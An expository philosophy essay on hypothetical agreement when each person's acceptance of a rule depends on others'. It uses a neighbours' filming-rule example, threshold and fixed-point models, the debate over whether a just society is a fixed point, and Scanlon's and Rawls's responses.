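# Hypothetical agreement when what each person would accept depends on what others accept

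## Hypothetical agreement and conditional acceptance

A hypothetical agreement is what people would agree to under specified, better conditions, whether or not they ever do. Philosophers in the social contract tradition appeal to these agreements to justify moral principles, political institutions and the authority of states. The method is easiest to apply when each person can answer independently. We can then imagine that everyone is well informed and fair-minded, ask which rule each person would accept, and compare the answers. The method is harder to apply when what each person would accept depends on what the others accept.

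Five neighbours share a stairwell, a courtyard and a bicycle shed, and are considering a rule against filming in any of them. Most would accept the rule only if enough of the others did. If they were better informed and more impartial, they might well agree to the rule when each assumed that the others accepted it, but might well not agree when each assumed that the others refused. The people, their values and the facts about cameras and burglaries are the same in both cases.

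A person accepts a rule when they treat it as binding on themselves and as a fair basis for demands on others. This is more than complying with the rule, since a neighbour who owns no camera complies with the filming rule without having accepted it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2025) draws the same distinction in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* when he asks why anyone should accept moral standards. People need reason both to keep to the standards themselves and to let the standards limit what they can demand of others. Acceptance is conditional when a person accepts a rule only if certain others, or enough others, accept it too.

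### What the imagined agreement is for

The main theories differ over who does the agreeing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls has people decide in advance how to regulate their claims against one another. They do so behind a "veil of ignorance", which deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and social circumstances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if rules that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. David Gauthier's parties are self-interested bargainers who, according to the encyclopedia's *Contractarianism*, gain one another's trust by becoming disposed to act morally whenever others are disposed to do the same. Gerald Gaus asks whether every member of the public has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a rule to no rule on the matter.

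Idealisation means changing people in imagination before asking what they would accept, for example by giving them fuller information or making them impartial. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) explains that its purpose is to keep irrelevant factors from influencing the choice. Idealisation makes contract theory "doubly counterfactual", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* puts it, because the theorist imagines both that a survey is held and that improved versions of the citizens answer it. Idealisation can go too far. An earlier version of the entry gives the example of parties so rational and well informed that they hold no religious beliefs. They would have no concern for freedom of religion, so their agreement would be of little help to citizens who do hold such beliefs and have to live with one another.

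Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone because nobody has actually made it. Stark agrees, but denies that this damages theories that use such agreements. In her example, a man weeds a garden unasked and then demands $25, arguing that the owner would have agreed to that price. He has no right to make the owner pay. But Stark argues that hypothetical consent is meant to show that principles are justified, in the sense that people have reason to follow them voluntarily. Political theories need separate arguments to show that citizens have an obligation to obey and that the state may force them to. Rawls, for example, relies on a natural duty to support just institutions. Moral theories need no separate argument for obligation, because a justified moral principle is already binding.

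Stark also reads Rawls and Thomas Nagel as holding that principles are just because ideal people would choose them. On the alternative view, the imagined agreement only illustrates the justice of the principles, which is the reason ideal people would choose them. On Stark's reading, it matters a great deal whether there is one thing that ideal people would choose.

### Why acceptance may depend on others

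A sensible person might make her acceptance conditional on what others accept for at least four reasons. Once the parties are idealised, these reasons do not all carry the same weight, and a theory that treats them alike will either overstate the problem or miss it.

The most familiar reason for making acceptance conditional on what others accept is the need for assurance. If one neighbour takes down her camera while the others keep theirs, she loses her own recordings of the bicycle shed but still appears in everyone else's. In Rawls's account, a sense of justice moves people to do their part if they think enough others will do theirs. *When Public Reason Fails Us*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, says more bluntly that people with a sense of justice "aren't suckers". Even if all citizens want to act justly, they might therefore all act unjustly because no one is sure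 that enough others will do their part.

*In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin, 2023) presents the problem as a game between two people who can each act rightly or wrongly. If both act rightly, each gets a payoff of 3. If both act wrongly, each gets 1. If only one acts rightly, that person gets 0 and the other gets 2. Each therefore does better by acting as the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other person acts rightly, acting rightly brings 3*p* on average and acting wrongly brings 1 + *p*, so acting rightly is better only if *p* is more than one half. Since the other person is reasoning in the same way, each has to form a belief about the other's belief, then a belief about the other's belief about that, and so on without end.

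Idealisation removes only part of this worry. Better information would dispel false suspicions about the neighbours, and good will would remove any wish to cheat. But the people in Hédoin's game can still end up acting wrongly together, even though none of them wishes to cheat. A theorist could stipulate that idealised people all comply, but that would assume much of what the agreement was supposed to establish. As a remedy, Rawls later proposed that citizens justify their political views by reasons they all share, so that each could see that the rest accept the same kind of principles. Thrasher and Vallier, in *The Fragility of Consensus*, argue that such assurance is itself fragile.

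Someone with nothing to fear may still object that carrying a burden alone is unfair. Scanlon discusses a person who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised, and who may have to rescue one after another. Her burden can be heavier because other passers-by don't help. Scanlon concludes that it would be reasonable to reject a principle allowing everybody to take no steps towards a better arrangement, such as a fence or a lifeguard, but he does not conclude that she may stop rescuing children. So unfairness may change what people owe one another without cancelling the original duty, and how far it makes acceptance conditional depends on the rule. "I will if you will" is easier to defend for a rule against filming, where the stakes are lower than a child's life.

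This concern also differs from a taste for equal shares. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out that models of people who simply prefer equitable payoffs cannot account for reciprocity, in which I am nice to others if I believe they will be nice to me. The preference itself depends on a belief about others. Making people more impartial should not remove this concern, because an impartial person can see that a lopsided burden is unfair whether it falls on her or on her neighbour. Gauthier's theory is an exception, since his bargainers have no concern for one another's interests and he must derive any fairness from mutual advantage.

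Some goods that rules protect exist only if people share the rules. Language is the clearest example. On Scanlon's account, privacy is partly like this. People have reason to want privacy whatever their society's customs, but they need conventions to define which kinds of looking, listening and reading are off limits, and different conventions could do this. One building might ban all filming in shared spaces, and another might allow a doorbell camera that sees only the doormat. A neighbour who privately adopts one of these standards does not create even a small amount of privacy for the building. Scanlon similarly says that when many schemes could prevent a harm but no one follows any of them, silently going along with one is no better than doing nothing.

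No amount of idealisation would remove this dependence, because it is a fact about the good and would remain even if people had no faults. However, Scanlon contrasts privacy with being killed, hurt or misled. A person's reasons for objecting to those things do not depend on whether anyone accepts a principle against them, and her reason for wanting a particular neighbour to accept such a principle does not vary with how many others do. Large parts of morality may therefore not face this problem.

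Finally, acceptance may depend on respect for other people's judgement. A neighbour may think the filming rule is good but hesitate because three sensible people on her landing think it is bad. Actual people do seem to take others' views into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect others both to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. Some of this may be plain conformity, which a theorist would want to idealise away.

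The neighbour has two remaining reasons to make her acceptance depend on that of others. First, she may treat their rejection as evidence that she has overlooked something. Idealisation should mostly remove this reason, because if she already has all the relevant information and reasons well from it, she has little to learn from their dissent. Second, she may think it disrespectful to make demands on people under a rule that they reject after careful thought. Idealisation does not remove this reason, provided that well-informed people can still disagree. Gaus thinks they can and will, and that a theorist can make the parties unanimous only by abstracting away the differences that made a contract necessary.

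### The circle in "full information"

Idealised people usually have full information. If the five neighbours were considering where to put a drain, this would include facts about pipes and rainfall, which don't depend on what anyone accepts. For a neighbour whose acceptance of the filming rule is conditional, one of the most important facts is which of the others accept it. She could decide if she knew this, but the others are in the same position and need to know her decision too. No one can have full information until everyone has decided, yet they need that information to decide. In the imagined survey, four or five of the forms would therefore come back marked "depends on the others".

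A theorist could break the circle by telling the idealised neighbours what the actual neighbours accept. That information is available, but using it brings back the ignorance and bias that idealisation was meant to remove. It also makes each idealised neighbour respond to what the others actually accept, when she needs to know what they would accept once idealised.

A better proposal is to tell everyone what each neighbour *would* accept given each possible pattern of acceptance among the rest. These conditions hold before anybody decides, so knowing them involves no circularity. They could even be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The neighbours could then work out which patterns are fixed points, meaning patterns in which each person responds as they would given everyone else's responses. If each neighbour would accept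 the rule if all the others accepted it, and refuse it if all the others refused, then universal acceptance and universal refusal are both fixed points.

Economists and philosophers call a situation an equilibrium when no one has reason to change their choice given what the others choose. When the choice is about what to accept, an equilibrium is a fixed point of this kind. Hédoin's game has two equilibria, one in which both people act rightly and one in which both act wrongly. It is a coordination game, in which people do better by matching one another and can match in more than one way. The neighbours might also face a coordination game if everyone would rather share either the total ban or the doorbell exception than have no rule, even though some prefer the ban and others the exception.

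If the conditions allow only one equilibrium, the circularity causes no problem. Fully informed neighbours can work out what they would all accept, so the claim that they "would agree" has a definite meaning. If there are two or more equilibria, the neighbours will know this, but being well informed and impartial does not guarantee that one of them will stand out. This is awkward for the position Stark defends, that a principle is just because ideal people would choose it, since ideal people might choose either of two incompatible rules depending on what each took the others to be choosing.

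Theorists differ on whether, when several agreements are each consistent, something actual, such as a commitment that real people share, is needed to settle on one. Scanlon's work suggests that it often is not, since the reasons for and against a principle can settle the matter before anyone accepts anything; he now regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. Some game theorists have hoped to show that fully rational people would all reason their way to the same equilibrium. Gaus thinks that reasoning leaves a set of acceptable rules and that a society settles on one by actually converging on it. On a view that draws on Margaret Gilbert's work, the people concerned have to make a joint commitment to one of the rules, which none of them can cancel alone.

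## When the conditions have one solution, several or none

### The acceptance map

Suppose a theorist has idealised the five neighbours and knows how each one's acceptance of the filming rule would depend on the others'. To find out what they would agree to, she can go through the possible patterns of acceptance. A pattern lists who accepts and who refuses, so with five people there are 2⁵ = 32 patterns. For each pattern, she works out what every neighbour would do if the others behaved as listed. The results also form a pattern, which may or may not match the one she started with.

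The *acceptance map* *F* takes each pattern *S* to the pattern it would produce in this way. The solutions to the neighbours' conditions are the fixed points of *F*, the patterns for which *F*(*S*) = *S*.

In the simplest case, a neighbour cares how many of the others accept but not which ones. Her threshold is the minimum number of others who must accept the rule for her to accept it. Suppose the five thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4. Nobody will accept alone, and each of the last two will accept only if all four others do.

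If *k* people accept, each of them has *k* − 1 others accepting alongside her, while each person who refuses has *k* others accepting. A pattern is therefore a fixed point if everyone who accepts has a threshold of *k* − 1 or less and everyone who refuses has a threshold above *k*. It is enough to check each size of group:

| Number accepting | Others accepting, for someone who accepts | Others accepting, for someone who refuses | Result |
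|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | Fixed point: everyone needs at least 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Fails: whoever accepts needs at least 1 other |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Fails: only the first two could stay, and the third would join them |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Fixed point if the first three accept, since the last two need 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Fails: at least one of the four needs 4 others |
| 5 | 4 | – | Fixed point: nobody needs more than 4 |

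Three of the 32 patterns are fixed points: nobody accepts, the first three accept, or everybody accepts. So the question "would these neighbours agree to the rule?" has three correct answers, even though the theorist knows what each neighbour would do in every circumstance. In the second solution, the two who refuse have nothing against the rule, and each would accept it if the other did. One neighbour's unconditional commitment could remove the first solution, which matters for the view that joint commitment determines which solution holds.

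### When more acceptance never puts anyone off

With thresholds, when more people accept, some neighbours may become willing to join them, but none becomes less willing. So if pattern *T* includes everyone who accepts in pattern *S*, then *F*(*T*) includes everyone who accepts in *F*(*S*). By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, every map of this kind has a smallest fixed point and a largest one, as ProofWiki's *Knaster-Tarski Lemma/Power Set* sets out. Everyone who accepts in the smallest also accepts in every other solution, and everyone who accepts in any solution also accepts in the largest.

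For a finite group the proof is short. We start from the pattern in which nobody accepts and apply the map repeatedly. Some people may accept after the first application. They still accept after the second, because nobody has dropped out, and others may join. The same holds at every later step, so the number of those who accept never falls. Since the group is finite, the map eventually returns the same pattern, which is a fixed point. It is the smallest one because nobody who refuses in another fixed point can ever join. Such a person refuses even when everyone who accepts in that other fixed point does so, and therefore also refuses when only some of them do. Starting with everyone accepting and letting people drop out leads to the largest fixed point by the same reasoning.

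If the two procedures end at the same pattern, that pattern is the only solution. Suppose the neighbours' thresholds were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If no one accepted at the start, the first would accept on her own, the second would join her, and so on to the fifth. If everyone accepted at the start, no one would drop out. Universal acceptance would then be the only solution, and it would be true without qualification that the neighbours "would agree".

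The theorem is about which solutions exist. People who keep adjusting to one another may never reach any of them. Suppose only the first of our original five neighbours accepts. She withdraws because no one else accepts, while the second neighbour joins because one other person does. Now only the second accepts, so he withdraws and the first rejoins. If everyone always revises at the same moment, this cycle continues indefinitely.

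The main reasons for making acceptance conditional all seem to make people more willing, or at least no less willing, to accept when more of the others do. This is true of a neighbour who wants assurance, who objects to carrying a burden alone, who wants a shared standard of privacy or who hesitates to impose a rule on people who reject it. When acceptance depends on others for these reasons, contract theorists can expect at least one solution, but not necessarily only one. The smallest solution may well be that nobody accepts.

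### How a small difference changes the answer

Changing one person can add a solution. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people milling around in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. Those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2, which raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person still breaks a window, but one rioter is no longer enough to bring in anybody else, and the riot ends there.

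Granovetter wrote *F*(*r*) for the proportion of the crowd whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. If a proportion *r* is rioting now, *F*(*r*) will be rioting a moment later, so the riot stops growing at a fixed point, where *F*(*r*) = *r*. The original crowd has one fixed point, in which everybody riots. The altered crowd has two, one in which only the window-breaker riots and one in which everybody does. Universal rioting is still a fixed point because each person is then joined by 99 others, and no threshold is higher than 99.

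The altered crowd stops at one rioter because it starts with none and people join in turn. The starting point determines which solution is reached. That is reasonable for a riot, which has to begin somewhere. An imagined agreement has no natural starting point, so a theorist has to justify starting from universal refusal to get the smaller solution, or from universal acceptance to get the larger one.

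Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. The example also gives reason to doubt the reverse inference, from what individuals are like to what they would agree on. A theorist who described all 100 idealised people correctly, except for an error of one in a single threshold, could be wrong about whether the description leaves room for disagreement.

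Some of this sensitivity comes from treating thresholds as exact. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds in which each person's probability of taking part rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes their threshold, and in which people can drop out again. In one of their two main settings, people departed from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because someone would sooner or later act early and fill the gap. Real groups may therefore be less fragile than Granovetter's crowd. This result is less useful to a theorist of hypothetical agreement, because acting before one's own conditions are met looks like the sort of mistake that idealisation is supposed to remove.

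In 2001, the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf proposed a model for large populations that shows more exactly when several solutions appear. It comes down to one equation:

*m* = tanh(β*h* + β*Jm*)

Each person either accepts, which counts as +1, or refuses, which counts as −1. The average choice is *m*, so the share of people accepting is (1 + *m*)/2. The term *h* measures how strongly each person has reason to accept regardless of what others do, and is negative if they have reason to refuse. *J* is the strength of the pull towards doing what others do. β (beta) measures how closely people's choices follow these two considerations. When β is low, personal factors that vary randomly between people have more influence. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1.

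The *m* on the right is the average choice people expect, and the *m* on the left is the average that results when they act on that expectation. A solution is an expectation that turns out to be correct, so it corresponds to a fixed point of the acceptance map.

Suppose that *h* is 0, so that people have no reason either way apart from what others do, and that β*J* is 1.5. There are then three solutions: *m* = 0, because tanh(0) = 0; *m* ≈ 0.86, because 1.5 × 0.86 = 1.29 and tanh(1.29) ≈ 0.86; and, by symmetry, *m* ≈ −0.86. The shares of people accepting are about 50, 93 and 7 per cent, respectively. The solution at 50 per cent is unstable. If people expect 51 per cent to accept, about 51.5 per cent will. If they then expect 51.5 per cent, slightly more will, and the share keeps rising in this way to about 93 per cent. If they instead start by expecting 49 per cent, the share falls to about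 7 per cent in the same way.

When *h* is 0, there are three solutions if β*J* is greater than 1 and only one if it is not. A reason to accept can also remove the extra solutions. With β*J* still at 1.5, the two lower ones disappear once β*h* exceeds about 0.21. If nobody cared what others did, a reason of that strength would lead only about 60 per cent of people to accept. With the pull towards doing what others do, about 96 per cent accept in the one remaining solution. So the reasons for a rule can leave only one possible outcome without being strong enough to persuade nearly everyone separately.

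Idealisation can also create solutions. Let *h* be 0.1 and *J* be 1. If β is 1, there is one solution, with about 81 per cent accepting. Suppose the theorist then removes some of the random personal factors as irrelevant, which raises β to 1.5. The reason for the rule and the pull of other people are unchanged, but there are now three solutions, with about 12, 34 and 95 per cent accepting. The theorist may have hoped to bring people closer to unanimity, but nearly everyone accepts in one of these solutions and nearly everyone refuses in another.

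### When no pattern reproduces itself

There may be no solution at all if acceptance by one person makes another less willing. Suppose that Ann accepts a rule only if Ben does, and Ben accepts it only if Ann does not. There are four patterns to check:

- If neither accepts, Ben would accept.
- If only Ben accepts, Ann would accept too.
- If both accept, Ben would refuse.
- If only Ann accepts, she would refuse.

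Each pattern leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first. There is no fixed point, so it is not true that Ann and Ben would agree, or that they would settle into any particular disagreement.

Ben might have such a condition because he has found Ann's judgement so unreliable that he treats her approval as evidence against a rule. Full information should remove that reason. Or he might want the filming rule to exist but also want one camera on the bicycle shed, and so be happy to follow the rule himself as long as Ann breaks it. In that case he is complying with the rule without accepting it, because he does not treat it as a fair basis for demands on Ann. Both explanations are therefore much less of a worry once people are idealised and acceptance means more than compliance. Other cases may be harder to dismiss, but for most theories of hypothetical agreement, having several solutions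 looks like a bigger problem than having none.

A general way to restore a solution is to let each person accept with some probability. Let *a* be the probability that Ann accepts and *b* the probability that Ben does. The possible pairs (*a*, *b*) fill a square whose corners are the four original patterns. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself must have a fixed point. A closed set includes its own edges, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The square meets these conditions. If Ann accepts with the same probability as Ben, and Ben accepts with the probability that Ann refuses, the map takes (*a*, *b*) to (*b*, 1 − *a*). At a fixed point *a* = *b* and *b* = 1 − *a*, so both probabilities are one half.

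Ann might be certain to accept if Ben's probability of accepting, *b*, is above one half, and certain to refuse if it is below. Her response then jumps at one half, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers such cases by allowing a point to have a set of responses. If Ann is indifferent when *b* is exactly one half, every probability from 0 to 1 is an acceptable response there. Like Brouwer's theorem, Kakutani's requires the set of possible points to be closed, bounded and convex. Every point must also have at least one response, the responses to each point must form a convex set, and the map must have a closed graph. The last condition means, roughly, that if a sequence of points and a response to each approach limits, the limiting response must be a response to the limiting point. Ann and Ben again have a solution at one half each. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem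 to prove that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose at random.

But a 50 per cent chance of accepting is hardly an agreement. If Ann and Ben each toss a coin, both accept only a quarter of the time. Whatever the result, one of them violates their own condition. If both accept, Ben should have refused, and if neither does, he should have accepted. If only one accepts, Ann has made the wrong choice. The probabilities are in equilibrium only before anyone knows the result. Someone who later makes a demand under the rule needs the other person to have accepted it, not just to have had a chance of accepting it.

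The numbers could instead stand for degrees of acceptance. This makes sense for some rules, since Ben might give the filming rule some weight without treating it as decisive, or accept it for the stairwell but not for the shed. However, a ban that covers only the stairwell is a different rule, and it would be clearer to ask Ann and Ben whether they accept that rule. In either case, we get a solution by changing the problem being solved.

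### Whether a just society has to be a fixed point

Political philosophers have recently argued over fixed points in connection with a different question, whether a just society would last. Rawls devoted about a third of *A Theory of Justice* to that question. In *Is Justice a Fixed Point?* (2023), Alexander Schaefer objects that Rawls and those who followed him asked whether an equilibrium is stable without first showing that one exists. People's values change, and a society whose values keep changing may never have an equilibrium.

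Schaefer's map takes the state of a society at one time to its state at the next, where a state is a list of numbers measuring such things as social equality and material welfare. A fixed point of this map is a state that continues forever once a society reaches it. A fixed point of the acceptance map, by contrast, is a pattern of responses that are consistent with one another at one time, given people's conditions at that time.

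Either kind of fixed point can occur without the other. Suppose the first three neighbours accept the filming rule, and a burglary then raises the third neighbour's threshold from 2 to 3. The old pattern is no longer a solution, because the third neighbour withdraws, leaving only the first two. Conversely, a notice in the lobby might keep people from filming for decades through habit alone, even if nobody accepts the rule behind it. Rawls needed both kinds. He argued that each citizen's best reply to others who give priority to the sense of justice is to do the same, which makes their plans an equilibrium, and he relied on that equilibrium to explain why just institutions would last.

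Schaefer bases his case for doubt on Kakutani's theorem. For each of the theorem's conditions, he describes a believable society that violates it. One society might come ever closer to full equality, or to full despotism, without ever reaching it, so the set of possible states doesn't include its end point. In another, the public idea of justice might shift gradually and then change all at once. If our own society resembles these, Schaefer argues, the burden of proof falls on theorists who assume that it has an equilibrium. He recommends that they instead study processes and ask whether a process is robust, meaning that it preserves certain general features while the society and its conception of justice keep changing.

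*The Stability of the Just Society* (Ingham and Wiens 2022) is a reply to an early version of the article. Its main objection is that Kakutani's conditions are sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. A society that breaks one of them may still have an equilibrium, and a theorist who thinks that a particular state is an equilibrium can check that state directly. Its example is two candidates who compete for votes by choosing positions on a line from 0 to 1. A candidate who moves slightly can go from losing to winning, so the game breaks the closed-graph condition. But if each voter likes a position less the further it is from her favourite, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which both candidates choose the median voter's favourite position. Our five neighbours are another example. Their 32 patterns are separate points, so they do not form a convex set and Kakutani's theorem does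 not apply. There are still three fixed points, and a small table was enough to find them.

This objection seems to defeat the attempt to shift the burden of proof. Rawls did not use Kakutani's theorem, and someone who doubts that his just society is an equilibrium has to find a fault in the argument he gave.

Ingham and Wiens also argue that Schaefer's doubts apply equally to the processes he prefers. The numbers in the model could describe how well processes prevent violent conflict or protect rights, for example. A robust process would then be a fixed point among processes, but one can just as easily imagine a process that keeps improving without ever becoming perfect, or one that a revolution overthrows.

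This is less convincing, because Schaefer asks only that a robust process keep *some* of its features. A society that alternated forever between two sets of institutions, both protecting free speech, would have no fixed point but would always protect free speech. Schaefer therefore does not need fixed points among processes. He would still have to show that a real society stays within the range he cares about, which may be no easier than showing that it stays at a fixed point.

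Weithman (2023), in *Fixed points and well-ordered societies*, defends Rawls partly by using Schaefer's own apparatus. Late in his career, Rawls conceded that citizens of a just society would probably not all hold the same conception of justice. Each would hold one of a family of liberal conceptions that protect basic rights, give those rights priority and guarantee people adequate means to use them. Weithman pictures this family as a ball in the space of possible states, with Rawls's own conception at the centre. A society could move around inside the ball as opinion shifts and still count as stable in the way that matters, even if it had no fixed point. Because of this concession, Rawlsians have to explain what would keep citizens inside the ball when they disagree about where in it their society should be.

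On this version of Rawls's view, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Both ask whether a changing society stays within certain limits, although Weithman would define those limits by a family of conceptions of justice and Schaefer by general features of a process. Schaefer's use of Kakutani's theorem gives little reason to doubt that equilibria exist. His simpler observation that values change is harder to answer. When values change, people's conditions for accepting a rule may change too, and the acceptance map changes with those conditions. A theorist who has shown that idealised citizens would all accept a rule, given one another's acceptance, therefore needs a further argument that they would go on accepting it.

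## The view that reasons settle agreement before anyone accepts

The neighbours' circle arose from asking what each person would accept given what the others accept. Scanlon asks instead whether anyone has sufficient reason to reject a rule, given the reasons other people have. A neighbour's reasons depend on how the rule would affect her life, and she has them whether or not anyone has accepted it. If this is the right question, a theorist can weigh everybody's reasons and reach a verdict without first working out who would accept the rule.

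Under Scanlon's 1998 formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. The formula mentions agreement, but agreement explains little of what makes an act wrong, which is why Scanlon regrets the name "contractualism". He thinks morality rests on facts about people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles.

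### A test that takes in reasons

The test compares the burden a principle places on someone with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if every alternative would burden someone else more, her burden gives her no reason to reject the principle. Suppose a ban on filming would stop one neighbour from recording the bicycle shed, while every alternative would leave another neighbour unable to come home without being filmed. If his burden is greater, she cannot reasonably reject the ban. His reason to reject the alternatives would be just as strong if he had missed the residents' meeting.

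Scanlon calls this form of justification "interactive" because whether one person's reasons are sufficient depends on other people's reasons. (He denies that Gaus's test is interactive in this sense.) He adds that anyone who considers rejecting a principle must also aim to find principles that others could not reasonably reject. He takes this aim to mean that Ann must take Ben's reasons into account when she considers rejecting a rule. Both sets of reasons exist before either verdict, and a single comparison of them gives both verdicts. This avoids the old circle, though it may seem that whether Ann can reasonably reject a rule depends on whether Ben can, and the other way round.

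If other people's acceptance never affects anyone's reasons, the acceptance map returns the same pattern whichever pattern we start from. The map therefore has exactly one fixed point, and we don't have to choose among several.

Scanlon allows that facts about reasons may not be fully determinate, in which case some moral questions have no definite answer. This indeterminacy does not make the view circular, since telling the neighbours what the others accept would not by itself remove it.

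A different difficulty arises if the reasons support more than one answer. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, points out that two complete sets of principles might both be reasonable. If adopting one means rejecting the other, people can reasonably reject each. No set then passes the test, and by Scanlon's formula no act is wrong. Adams proposes that "reject" should mean refusing to treat a set of principles as an acceptable basis for justifying conduct. Several sets can then pass, and they will all disallow some of the same acts.

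On that reading, pointing a camera into a neighbour's bedroom is wrong whether the building should ban all filming or allow doorbell cameras, because both rules forbid it. A doorbell camera breaks only the total ban, so reasons alone don't settle whether it is wrong. Adams thinks Scanlon regards such cases as relatively peripheral to morality. If they are common, the view settles much less than it first seems to.

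### Killing, privacy and polluted air

Scanlon treats killing, injury and deceit as wrong in themselves (*malum in se*), and invasions of privacy as wrong because they violate a convention (*malum prohibitum*).

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon moves most pollution into the second class. Derek Parfit had described polluting acts that each cost other people less than ten cents, or shorten their lives by less than a minute, but do serious harm when many people perform them. Scanlon says he had failed to notice how far most such cases depend on conventions. He now thinks a single polluting act is wrong because it violates an established norm. The accumulated harm to each victim explains why people need the norm.

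An established norm gets its moral force from what Scanlon calls the Principle of Established Practices, which he stated in 1998 and restated in 2025. It applies when people need some practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want, and when they widely accept a practice of that kind which is not unnecessarily burdensome or unfair. It is then wrong not to comply. The justification uses his ordinary test:

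1. Without some such practice, people would face results that each of them has reason to object to.
2. Each person therefore has reason to reject a principle that permits violations of the practice they have.
3. People who would like to violate the practice have reasons on the other side, since complying costs them something.
4. If the practice is not unnecessarily burdensome or unfair, these reasons are too weak to defeat the objection in step 2.
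5. People can therefore reasonably reject the permissive principle, and violating the practice is wrong.

The result is a fixed principle whose requirements depend on local practice. For example, "Comply with the acceptable practice that your society has" holds both in a building that bans filming and in one that allows doorbell cameras, but residents of the two buildings have to do different things.

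Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, gives two everyday examples. It is wrong to jump a bus queue in London but not in Rome, where there is no norm of queuing for buses. Leaving only a 10 per cent tip is wrong in New York, while diners in Tokyo need not tip.

Tipping also raises a problem for Scanlon's wording. Lovett has never been a waiter and gains little or nothing from the tipping norm, yet he thinks it binds him. Scanlon's principle covers only practices that prevent a result that *each* of us has strong reason not to want. So either every diner has strong reason to want waiters to earn enough, or the principle does not apply to tipping. Lovett's own theory avoids this problem by arguing that people have a collective obligation to ensure that workers earn enough, that norms are often the most reliable way to meet such obligations, and that each person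 owes a fair share of the effort of maintaining good norms.

Valentini argues instead, in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, that norms bind us when they express people's authentic and permissible commitments and obeying them is not too burdensome. Lovett replies that Londoners would have no obligation to allocate bus seats by rock-paper-scissors even if everyone in France were committed to their doing so. Scanlon, Lovett and Valentini all explain why a norm binds the people who already have it.

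### When there is no rule yet

If no norm exists, the Principle of Established Practices does not apply. Scanlon thinks people still have a duty to make some effort to establish one, because it is reasonable to reject a principle that lets everyone do nothing or quietly follow a scheme of their own. They might say publicly that a norm is needed and that they are willing to comply, perhaps complying openly as a sign of good faith. The argument requires people to take part in the social process of selecting a norm, but he says it does not "legislate" which one to follow.

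Scanlon compares this with Rawls's natural duty of justice, which also has two parts. People must comply with existing just institutions that apply to them, and must help to create just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when doing so is not too great a burden on them. The second part does not specify what each person must do or how much. Scanlon suggests that, at a minimum, it is wrong to give no weight to the reasons for getting a needed norm accepted.

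How much this helps the five neighbours depends on what is holding them back. If there is only one sensible rule and each hesitates because she fears being the only one to follow it, public declarations of willingness may be enough, because they show each neighbour that the others will join her. But if the total ban and the doorbell exception are both acceptable, all five can do what Scanlon requires and still have no rule. They might all declare that they would follow either one, or two might campaign for the ban and two for the exception while the fifth offers to support whichever wins.

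Lovett adds that people who want to set up a norm should consider how feasible each candidate is as well as how good it is. Feasibility depends largely on what other people will support, so even neighbours who agree completely about the reasons for each rule may need to know what the others will do before choosing which one to promote.

### Rawls's single chooser

Rawls avoids the circle in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the parties behind the veil of ignorance all have exactly the same information. They also want the same kinds of goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, because these are useful whatever their aims turn out to be. Unlike the parties in some other contract theories, they have no differences to bargain over. If they all reason equally well, they will reach the same conclusion, so Rawls infers that we can study the choice of any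 one of them. The agreement becomes one person's decision, and that person does not have to predict what anyone else will decide.

Being alike guarantees only that the parties rank the options alike. If two conceptions of justice tied for first place, each party would know that the others faced the same tie, but knowing this would not help them break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Amartya Sen's objection that the parties could not decide between several reasonable principles. Rawls therefore needs an argument that one conception is better than its rivals from the parties' point of view. Once he has it, their agreement adds nothing. This fits his description of the original position as a way to work out what our convictions about justice imply, and in that respect he is close to Scanlon.

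Once the veil of ignorance is lifted, people's choices again depend on what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* describes a "strict compliance condition", under which the parties assume that people will comply with the principles the parties choose. Actual citizens have no such guarantee, and on Rawls's account their willingness to do their part depends on assurance that enough others will do theirs. The choice of principles may therefore have one solution while compliance has two, as in Hédoin's game. The parties' choice identifies the better of these two solutions but does not ensure that citizens reach it.

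Rawls's later work makes the choice of principles less definite, because citizens of his just society may hold any of a family of liberal conceptions of justice. Gaus, quoted in D'Agostino's *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, says that Rawls had characterised a theory of justice by a choice from one standardised perspective, but that his later view allows several, which yield different conceptions. One chooser can therefore no longer stand for everybody, and Gaus asks in what sense a theorist can then claim to have identified *the* principles of justice.

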